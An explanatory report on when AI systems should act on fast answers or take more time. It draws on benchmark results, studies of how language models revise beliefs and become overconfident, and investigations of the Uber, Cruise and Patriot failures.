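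The two lists contain partly different models, so their rankings are hard to compare directly. But nine models are on both lists, and their order in one version is almost unrelated to their order in the other. The rank correlation is −0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

The number of moves helps explain the change. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct made 492 moves per game, while the version of the same model that reasons first made 95. The faster version made errors in 31% of its commands, compared with 19% for the slower one, but this probably did little harm because it could issue another command almost at once. Speed alone was not enough, though. Kimi-K2-Instruct also answers without long reasoning, but it was near the bottom of both lists. GLM-4.6 did well in both versions, and Li and colleagues attribute part of its success in real time to the efficient servers that ran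 it. An operator can therefore sometimes use better hardware to get faster answers instead of accepting worse decisions.

### Which decisions can a fast model take?

Many decisions don't become outdated in a few seconds, and for these the reason to use a fast model has to be its accuracy, its price or the waiting time it saves. For *System1-Arena*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 92,125 questions from 268 public sources, on tasks ranging from spotting phishing messages to forecasting prices. They asked 30 models to give a probability for every possible answer.

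They measured the quality of these probabilities with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the truth. A perfect score is 0. On a yes-or-no question, a model that gives one answer 90% scores 0.02 if that answer is right and 1.62 if it is wrong, while a model that gives both answers 50% always scores 0.5. The score therefore depends on both accuracy and calibration.

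These results cover 87 tasks in which a model judges a fixed piece of information. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reasons before it answers, while GPT-6 Luna ran with reasoning turned off.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Median latency | Price per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.1% | 0.232 | 2.29 s | $10.38 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.2% | 0.461 | 1.28 s | $0.143 |
| Jev | 72.6% | 0.349 | 0.32 s | $0.052 |

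Jev did better than Luna on all four measures, so an operator has little reason to wait for Luna for this kind of work. Opus 5.5 makes 85 fewer mistakes per 1,000 decisions than Jev. For each mistake it avoids, the operator pays about 12 cents more and waits about 23 seconds longer in total. If a typical mistake does more harm than that, Opus 5.5 is the better choice, provided that its answers don't go out of date.

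These averages hide large differences between subjects:

| Type of decision | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and moderation | 86.2% | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| Retrieval and matching | 78.8% | 75.2% | 77.0% |
| Dialogue | 76.5% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 91.6% | 75.3% | 81.9% |
| Code | 82.0% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Tables and other structured data | 95.2% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
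| Forecasting | 61.6% | 49.2% | 44.1% |

In safety and moderation, waiting for Opus 5.5 gains nothing. If the latencies in retrieval and forecasting are the same as the overall ones, avoiding one mistake takes about 110 seconds of extra waiting in retrieval and about 11 seconds in forecasting.

Jev is furthest behind in forecasting, where speed often matters least. One of the questions is which of three energy commodities will rise most in price over the next 90 days. Waiting two more seconds for such a forecast does no harm, so the fast model's speed doesn't make up for its mistakes. Feedback comes after three months, too late to correct similar forecasts made in the meantime.

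### Fast or slow, a model can be too sure

The Brier scores also show overconfidence that accuracy alone would hide. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, was slightly more accurate than Jev without reasoning, at 73.9%, but had a worse Brier score of 0.474. It gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 99.9% on 87% of the questions. Since it was wrong about a quarter of the time, it must have been almost certain and wrong on at least about 13% of the questions. An operator who wanted to pass only the doubtful cases to a slower model couldn't use these probabilities to find them.

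Reasoning doesn't necessarily fix this. When Chen and colleagues allowed Qwen3.8-27B up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4% and its Brier score got worse.

Interrupting a model's reasoning can also make it less accurate than not letting it reason at all. DiffusionGemma, another open model, was right 69.7% of the time with reasoning turned off, but only 56.3% when the researchers cut its reasoning off after 128 tokens. Almost all of the loss also appeared when they cut it off before the first token, so switching to reasoning mode was the main cause. The models also weren't told how much reasoning they would be allowed. Still, a reasoning model may not be an anytime algorithm, which has a usable answer ready whenever the deadline comes, so a designer who expects interruptions has to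 test for this.

### Long tasks

When a task has many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Chen and colleagues let models act in 127 environments where success was clearly defined, including web shopping, software repair, household tasks and puzzles:

| Model | Single steps judged correctly | Long tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 71.3% | 32.9% |
| Decision-2.0-Vega-27B | 67.8% | 26.5% |
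| GPT-6 Luna | 69.1% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 67.8% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.8% | 5.7% |
| The four small fast models | 34.2% to 46.4% | at most 3.1% |

Three of these models were equally good at single steps but differed greatly in how well they completed tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors may accumulate as a task goes on. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 36% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in 12%.

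Gemma-4-31B answered without reasoning, so its results in the table aren't evidence for careful thought. On a local server it took about 60 milliseconds per request in the single-judgement tests, less than Jev's 321 milliseconds, which included network time. The gap between Gemma and the small models therefore seems to reflect model size more than time spent. We don't know how much a strong reasoning model would gain on the long tasks, because Opus 5.5 wasn't run on them.

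A better test of speed compares two ways of using the same model. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Luna both as an ordinary language model that writes its answer and as a decision service that returns probabilities directly. The decision service cut median latency from 1.28 seconds to 0.14 seconds, while accuracy on single judgements fell by only 2.6 percentage points, to 68.6%. The harm can be much greater over a series of decisions. The share of long tasks completed fell by about a quarter, from 22.9% to 16.9%.

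Only 14 of the 138 environments in System1-Arena keep running while a model decides, so answering quickly gave no advantage in most of them. Among those 14, Jev got through a simulated roundabout in seven out of ten attempts but lost all ten games of Pong 21–0.

### What games and simulators leave out

None of these tests isolates the harm from a mistake, and some barely count it. RealtimeBench scores the furthest progress a player makes, so a player that crashes loses only the progress it would have made afterward. StreamDecisionBench gives every wrong second the same weight, whether the application is recording a card number or showing the wrong slide. A fast, reckless agent can therefore score better on these tests than it would deserve to in a warehouse.

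The simulated environments are also unusually stable. The rules of Tetris stay the same from one task to the next, and the model never has to adapt to an unannounced change of setting, such as a new warehouse. Models in RealtimeBench also receive an accurate text description of the game, while a real robot has to interpret camera images first, which takes time and introduces errors.

Rare long delays also get too little attention. In its live environments, System1-Arena assumes that every decision takes the model's median response time. But in RealtimeBench's Mario tasks, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model built for speed, had a median response time of 0.88 seconds and took more than 13 seconds for one response in 20. A low median does not make a vehicle safe if it sometimes takes 13 seconds to react.

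In trading, details that many studies leave out could reverse the result. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 AI trading systems that researchers had tested on simulated or real markets. Only 47 studies reported transaction costs, and only 47 specified how orders would be carried out. The simulation by Kang and colleagues assumes that an agent's price gets steadily worse the longer it takes to respond. The more a real market departs from that assumption, the less their measured tradeoff between speed and quality applies.

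### Matching the policy to the environment

The measurements and the earlier theory suggest the following policies. The evidence is much stronger for the speed of change than for the other features, because researchers could vary that speed without changing the task.

| Feature of the environment | Act on a fast answer if | Take more time if | Evidence from these tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | The right answer often changes before a slow answer arrives | It rarely changes in that time | Direct: the same tasks at different speeds |
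| Harm from a mistake | It is small compared with the harm from waiting | It is large compared with the harm from waiting | Indirect: trading needed more accuracy than Street Fighter |
| Undoing a mistake | The next decision can correct it | It is permanent or spoils later steps | Indirect: weak results on long tasks |
| Base rates | They match the cases the fast response was built on | They have changed or are unknown, and new evidence is available | None |
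| Feedback | It comes soon and shows which answers were wrong | It comes late, or only after some actions | None |

These features can conflict. When a person steps in front of a moving robot, the right answer changes within a fraction of a second, and a mistake may be permanent. Thinking longer at that moment won't help, and a quick guess is dangerous. But unlike a player in RealtimeBench, a robot can often give itself more time. If it halves its speed before a blind corner, it has twice as long to decide before reaching it.

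## Do language models revise their first answer as the evidence warrants?

In experiments, language models usually revise their first answers, but often by the wrong amount. This matters for a robot that a language model controls. Slowing down before a corner helps the robot only if it uses the extra seconds to correct the answer it would have given at once. That first answer works as a fast prior, and later advice, observations and reasoning should move it as far as the evidence warrants.

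### When a model can see its first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, separated the effect of having already answered from the effect of new evidence. Their main experiment has two turns:

1. The model chooses between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers record the probability it gives to each answer, rescaled to be well calibrated.
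2. The model gets the question again, with advice that supposedly comes from another model of stated accuracy, between 50% and 100%. The advice agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it or is blank. The model then gives its final answer.

In half the trials, the model could see its first answer during the second turn. In the other half, the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Hiding a first answer this way would be impossible with people, because they remember what they said.

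Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible to it and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer but changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, because its answers vary from one attempt to the next.

This looks like stubbornness, yet Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. On a question with two options, an ideal Bayesian switches only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched far more readily:

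| Accuracy of the opposing advice | An ideal Bayesian switches if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most striking because advice that is right half the time contains no information. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreeing advice moved it about 1.1 times as far as it should have.

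Both findings can be true because the two errors have different causes. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, without any new evidence. Opposing advice then lowered that confidence too much. Suppose the model is 80% confident and gets opposing advice that is 70% accurate. By Bayes' rule, the odds should fall from 4 to 1 to 1.7 to 1, or 63%. If the answer is hidden, the model's confidence falls 2.58 times as far as it should, to 37%, so it switches. If the answer is visible, its confidence falls about twice as far as it should, which would leave 46%, but the 21-point increase brings this up to 67%, so the model keeps its answer with close to the correct confidence.

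The errors also nearly cancelled in the data. When the advice opposed Gemma's answer and the answer was visible, the model was overconfident by only 9 points on average, so a test limited to that condition would have made its confidence look almost accurate. Gemma was underconfident by 30 points when the answer was hidden, and overconfident by 21 when the answer was visible and the advice was blank.

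Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma was just copying the answer it saw. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so its final answer still depended on the question. They also told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Seeing the answer then no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it, with changes in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

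This is statistically backwards, because another model's answer is partly independent evidence, while a model's own answer comes from the same knowledge it will use again. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar "ownership bias" in six open models, which gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user.

People show a related bias. After judging which way a cloud of dots is moving, they shift their estimate of the exact direction toward their first judgement. One explanation is that committing to a choice saves the effort of keeping the alternatives in mind. Gemma's bias didn't save time in this experiment, since the model processed a prompt of about the same length whether or not its answer was visible.

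Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to stick to visible answers, and the first two overreacted to opposing advice. The researchers couldn't measure overreaction in o1-preview, the only one of the three that reasons at length, because OpenAI didn't give access to its probabilities. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Competing Biases Underlie Overconfidence and Underconfidence in LLMs*. All the models in the study are old, so the results give good reason to test current models for both errors but don't establish how large the errors are now.

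### How many observations is a belief worth?

Two agents with the same estimate can respond very differently to new evidence, as the coin priors at the start showed. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, therefore measured both what a model predicts (the content of its belief) and how many new observations that prediction is worth (its weight, which is the same as prior strength). They used a coin with an unknown chance of heads:

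1. Give the model 64 tosses, either as a full record of heads and tails or as a summary such as "48 heads and 16 tails".
2. Add 16 new tosses, of which 25% or 75% are heads.
3. Ask for an estimate.
4. Repeat this with different old and new tosses, and calculate how strongly the estimate depends on the share of heads in each.

The weight is then

16 × (effect of the old share) / (effect of the new share).

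For an ideal reasoner that starts with a uniform prior, the old share has an effect of 64/82 and the new share has an effect of 16/82. The 64 old tosses therefore have a weight of 64, whether the reasoner got the record or the summary. If the two shares had equal effects, the old tosses would have a weight of only 16.

The researchers asked two questions that should give the same result: how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and how likely heads is on the next toss. Every number in this table should be 64:

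| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Nine open models were given the results of 64 tosses. When the results came as a record, the models revised their answers as much as 20 to 53 tosses would warrant, depending on the model. When the results came as a summary, the range was 9 to 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion.

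Li and colleagues propose that these models work out the answer again from the text each time instead of keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief, and that how the text presents the evidence affects how much it counts. For example, in 74% of its answers about the next 100 tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the share of heads stated in the summary and ignored the 16 new tosses. Its weight of 100 is therefore an average over answers that ignored the new evidence and answers that used it.

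The researchers also changed some models' internal activity directly, which can produce the same prediction as a record of tosses when the text contains no such record. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses removed at least three quarters of the planted difference in predictions, while a genuine record of 16 tosses kept about 42% of its effect. An unrelated passage about a library left the planted prediction in place, so the new evidence was what removed it. But in Qwen3.8-27B the planted prediction lasted at least as well as one based on a genuine record, so the explanation may not fit every kind of model.

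### The time it takes to count

Reasoning before answering largely fixed the problem. Three of the open models wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form.

Giving old evidence the correct weight in this way takes time. With a record of 64 tosses, the typical response was between 1,926 and 11,149 tokens long, depending on the model, which takes 19 seconds to almost two minutes at 100 tokens per second. With a summary, the models needed less than half as many tokens, and the final answer matched the true counts in 94% to 99% of cases. With a record, it matched in only 64% to 79%, because the models miscounted. A model may not have time to work through a record if the right answer changes every few seconds.

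Some leading proprietary models did much better. With reasoning switched off, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 64, whether it saw a record of them or a summary. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave the record a weight of 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight of 66, though its reasoning can't be switched off and typically used 156 tokens. Greater size didn't help the open models, but these results show that the error isn't inevitable. The researchers could see only the replies, so they couldn't tell what computation came before them.

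### What this means for memory summaries

An agent that works for a long time may have to compress its records to fit the amount of text it can process. Suppose the warehouse robot replaces its log of 64 aisles with a note that 48 were clear. An operator then moves it to a new warehouse, where only 4 of the first 16 aisles are clear. Pooling the counts gives an estimate of 65% clear. If the model gives the note as much weight as 151 observed aisles, it will estimate 70%, and if it gives the note as much weight as 9, it will estimate 43%.

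The error can go in either direction, even in the same model, so a designer can't correct it by multiplying every count by a fixed number. Qwen3-32B gave a summary twice its proper weight for one question and two thirds of its proper weight for the other. A summary should still include the number of observations, because nobody can calculate the right weight without it, but the number helps only if the model uses it in a calculation.

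The wording of a prompt can also stop a model from revising a belief. Li and colleagues told models to assume a certain chance of heads, in wordings that ranged from a plain "assume" to an order to disregard any observations. None of the three proprietary models revised the figure. When the figure was instead presented as a report from a source with a known track record, the same models gave it only about as much weight as one or two tosses. So an operator who tells the robot in its prompt to assume 90% of aisles are clear could fix that belief permanently, even if the operator meant it as a starting estimate.

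A model can also start with a very strong prior. Before Llama-3.1-8B was given any toss results, its estimate for the next 100 tosses was as firm as if it were already based on 887 tosses. Sixteen tosses would move such an estimate less than 2% of the way toward the frequency observed in them.

### The Martingale Score

A good reasoner can't expect its next piece of evidence to raise or lower its belief on average. For example, the robot with the first sensor has a prior of 1% that the aisle is blocked. The sensor gives a warning about 10% of the time, which raises the belief to 9.2%. The other 90% of the time, it gives no warning and the belief falls to 0.1%. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly 1%. If the robot expected its belief to rise on average, it should raise it now.

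Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use it to test whether reasoning entrenches a model's starting view. Over many questions, they fit a straight line:

change in belief = M × (starting belief) + constant.

The slope M, called the Martingale Score, should be 0. If it is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to beliefs that start low. With an M of 0.1, beliefs of 80% and 20% typically move another 6 percentage points apart with each step of reasoning.

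The researchers tested six models on three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper. A judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. These are the scores for ordinary step-by-step reasoning with no special instructions:

| Model | Forecasts | Contested opinions | Paper decisions |
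|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

Every score except GPT-4o's for forecasts was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers also tried two other sets of instructions, and 51 of the 54 scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive. Entrenchment was weakest for forecasts, averaging 0.037, and strongest for contested opinions, averaging 0.103. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made almost no difference overall.

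In forecasting, models and prompts with scores further from zero also produced less accurate probabilities. The forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50% when the score was near 0, but worse when it was 0.04.

A model that never changes its belief scores 0, so it passes the test despite being completely dogmatic. A positive score can also come from a first answer that is too cautious. If a model starts at 60% on claims that its knowledge supports at 80%, further reasoning will predictably raise its belief and improve its accuracy. High scores are linked to poor forecasts, which suggests that excessive caution isn't the main cause of positive scores in forecasting. We can't rule it out for contested opinions, because there is no agreed truth to check against.

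The six models are also old. DeepSeek R1, the only one trained to reason at length, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others, but He et al. didn't study such models systematically.

### Confidence in debates

Debates provide a simple test of overconfidence, because two opponents' chances of winning must add up to 100%. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 three-round debates on public policy. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning.

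| Debate | Average confidence after the first speech | After the last |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| A model against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| The same, and told that its chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

The debaters' average confidence should be 50% throughout. In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with confidence of 75% or more. Human college debaters are also overconfident, averaging 65% in an earlier study that Prasad and Nguyen cite.

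Part of the rise may come from the timing. Each model stated its confidence just after writing its own speech and before it saw the opponent's speech from the same round, so its latest points had always gone unanswered. A calibrated debater would allow for this, since it knows its opponent is also making new points. The models also had to argue for one side, so the results may not apply to a model that is trying to find the truth.

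He et al. also had models debate copies of themselves. For forecasts, this produced no statistically clear entrenchment with any model or prompt, although the estimates were noisy. He et al. used an outside judge to measure belief, while Prasad and Nguyen asked the debaters. A debate may therefore inform someone who reads both sides even as it makes each debater more confident in its own side. For paper decisions, though, debate often increased entrenchment even when the judge measured it.

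### Does longer reasoning revise an early answer or defend it?

To tell whether a model should keep reasoning, we have to compare its current answer with the one it would eventually give. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) describe two lines of reasoning that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. If the current answer is 75% likely to be right in the first and 25% in the second, the model should stop the first and continue the second. A forecast of the final result can't distinguish them because it is 50% for both. An accurate forecast already accounts for the effect of further reasoning, so it shows no predictable drift even when that reasoning is making the answer worse.

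Researchers measured how further reasoning affected a small reasoning model's accuracy on mathematics problems. They took 379 points where the model already had a correct answer and let it continue four separate times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points the model kept the correct answer all four times.

They then inserted a false correction into the model's reasoning at 90 of these points, saying that it had made an error and giving a wrong answer. When the researchers forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32% of the time. When they let the model continue, its final answer was right 94% of the time, almost the same as without the false correction. So longer reasoning can repair a bad belief, but a deadline just after the mistake would usually have led to a wrong answer.

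Longer reasoning can also look harmful when it isn't, because the problems a model is still working on late are mostly the hard ones, as with people's slow decisions. Among problems the small model was still working on, its answers improved by 8.5 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, but the easier problems dropped out of the average, which lowered it by 16.8 points. Stopping work on every problem at the ideal moment would have raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points but saved 39% of the tokens, so the main benefit of stopping early in these tests was the time saved.

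Much of a language model's later reasoning doesn't change its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens in five models came after the model had first reached its final answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) that models often move from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55%, with little loss of performance.

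The models in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) worked out their answers as they reasoned, rather than starting with an answer and only looking for reasons to support it. Fewer than 4% of the answers that ended up correct were available after the first step of reasoning, and accuracy rose gradually from there.

Reasoning that continues after a model favours an answer may be a useful check or an empty defence, depending on whether it would catch a mistake. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) studied errors made on multiple-choice tests by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was already ranked first by the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed there. But the researchers looked only at questions the model ultimately got wrong, so this figure can't show how many early mistakes it corrected.

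Models may revise better when they can check their work. A mathematical error conflicts with steps the model has already written, but a one-sided argument about a contested opinion may not conflict with anything. This would explain why a small model recovered from a false correction in mathematics, while larger ones drifted toward their starting views on ChangeMyView. But the studies used different models and methods, so testing this directly would require giving the same model both kinds of problem.

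### Do these numbers deserve the name of belief?

Researchers have measured a model's "belief" as the probability it gives to its next token, as a number it states, and as a judge's reading of its reasoning. These measures can disagree. When the share of heads in a record of 64 tosses rose by 10 points, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of writing heads next rose by 7.4 points, but its stated estimate for the next 100 tosses rose by only 0.2. When a source told the model the chance of heads instead, its stated estimate followed the source almost exactly, while its probability of writing heads next hardly moved.

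The term is ambiguous for this model because it has two numbers for the same coin, and they respond to different evidence. He and colleagues avoid the problem by studying only the beliefs a model expresses in its output, without asking whether it believes anything as a person does. Li and colleagues distinguish what a model reports from how it predicts and revises. They leave open a third test, whether a model can predict its own revisions better than an observer who sees only the text.

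For an agent that has to act, it is most useful to call a number a belief to the extent that it guides what the agent does, changes in proportion to the evidence, and stays the same however one asks for it. Gemma's token probabilities meet the first condition fairly well. When its answer was hidden and the advice was blank, Gemma changed its answer more often the less confident it was. The probabilities fail the second condition, because Gemma's confidence rose when it was shown its own answer, which added no new evidence.

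Inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model has no beliefs. People's confidence also depends too much on how striking the evidence is and too little on how much there is, and we still say they have beliefs. The measures also agree better in larger models. Qwen3.8-27B's stated estimate followed the record almost exactly, and its next-token probability responded to what a source told it. Li and colleagues cite 2026 work by Smolin and Wilder in which a single underlying degree of belief predicted the outputs of strong models.

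A designer has to know whether a model's token probabilities or its stated estimates control the action. If a robot acts on its token probabilities but its operator checks only its stated estimates, the operator could see an estimate change after new evidence while the robot keeps driving as before.

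## When have fast assumptions failed in deployed systems?

Machines that act quickly in public usually record what they detect and do, so investigators can reconstruct a failure almost moment by moment. Official records on three self-driving car companies and one missile defence system describe cases in which the machine relied on a built-in assumption instead of evidence it already had or could have waited for.

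### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the software made of her:

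| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
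| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its type, such as following the lane for vehicles and bicycles. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it ignored the earlier positions. The woman's steady movement toward the car's lane was the most useful evidence the software had, however it classified her, and it discarded that evidence several times in four seconds.

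The software also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. In practice, its model was misspecified because it left out the true explanation. Uber had enough experience to anticipate such crossings, since its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

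The car had enough time to stop. Under the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. The software therefore had about three and a half seconds after first detecting her to start braking, but it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the human operator was supposed to take over. But a stop within the limits was already impossible when the second began, so the delay didn't by itself make the crash unavoidable. The software was also designed not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and planned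 a gradual slowdown instead, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The operator was the main safeguard, but she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes and to include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. It also made the software brake hard immediately in an emergency, even when braking could only soften the impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber stopped switching off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during tests, too. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, simulated 20 variations of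 the pedestrian's movements, and the factory-fitted braking alone avoided a collision in 17 of them, assuming ideal sensors.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released a root-cause analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent, together with a law firm's report. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their timings:

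| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but it checks only for conflicts with the taxi |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, at the last moment when braking could avoid her |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering |
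| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side collision |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | The taxi starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the first impact, but that an attentive driver would have noticed it and investigated before moving again.

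Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose whether to pull over or stay put after a collision based on features such as where the impact was. The woman was low on the ground, and the software's estimate of her position was wrong, so it registered a side collision instead of a frontal one. The rule for side collisions was to stop in the outermost lane. The taxi was already there, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place, so it drove on. If the software had been right about either the collision or the lane, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was.

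The taxi's software had evidence that something was wrong. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them. One wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software finally stopped the taxi because the wheels were turning at different speeds, but it still hadn't recognised that a person was trapped. Koopman notes that the taxi might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

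Koopman criticises the system for in effect losing track of a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. Exponent found that the wrong position affected what the taxi did after the collision, but the unstable classification didn't, because the software treated everything other than a vehicle as it would a pedestrian. A more accurate record of where she was might therefore have kept the taxi still, but a better label wouldn't have.

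The pull-over also began only a twentieth of a second after the taxi had stopped. Remote staff connected to its cameras within five seconds of the impact, but by then the taxi was already moving again. Waiting in a traffic lane for a few more seconds carries some risk, but far less than moving with a person underneath. The value of computation was therefore high, but the software spent almost no time on it.

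Cruise changed its collision detection software so that the taxi would have stayed still in these circumstances. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet has a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles, roughly Cruise's total at the time, without such a collision. Ordinary driving was therefore unlikely to expose the fault before it hurt someone.

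### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is a US air defence system that launches missiles from the ground. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own coalition, killing three people. Their computers had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

A missile battery fired on a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's radar display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft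 as its flight path changed.

The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide instead of the threat known to exist in Iraq. The Tornado met them just by starting its descent. Its failure to answer the battery's query was also misleading, since its transponder had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery couldn't try a second kind of query because nobody had loaded the codes for it. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew couldn't easily check with others who had a fuller picture of the airspace.

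The crew had trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little of that training on false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The fault lay largely in assumptions that other people had built into those procedures.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the system's operating procedure was poorly matched to the war. The procedure was largely automatic, as it would need to be under heavy missile attack. But in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile.

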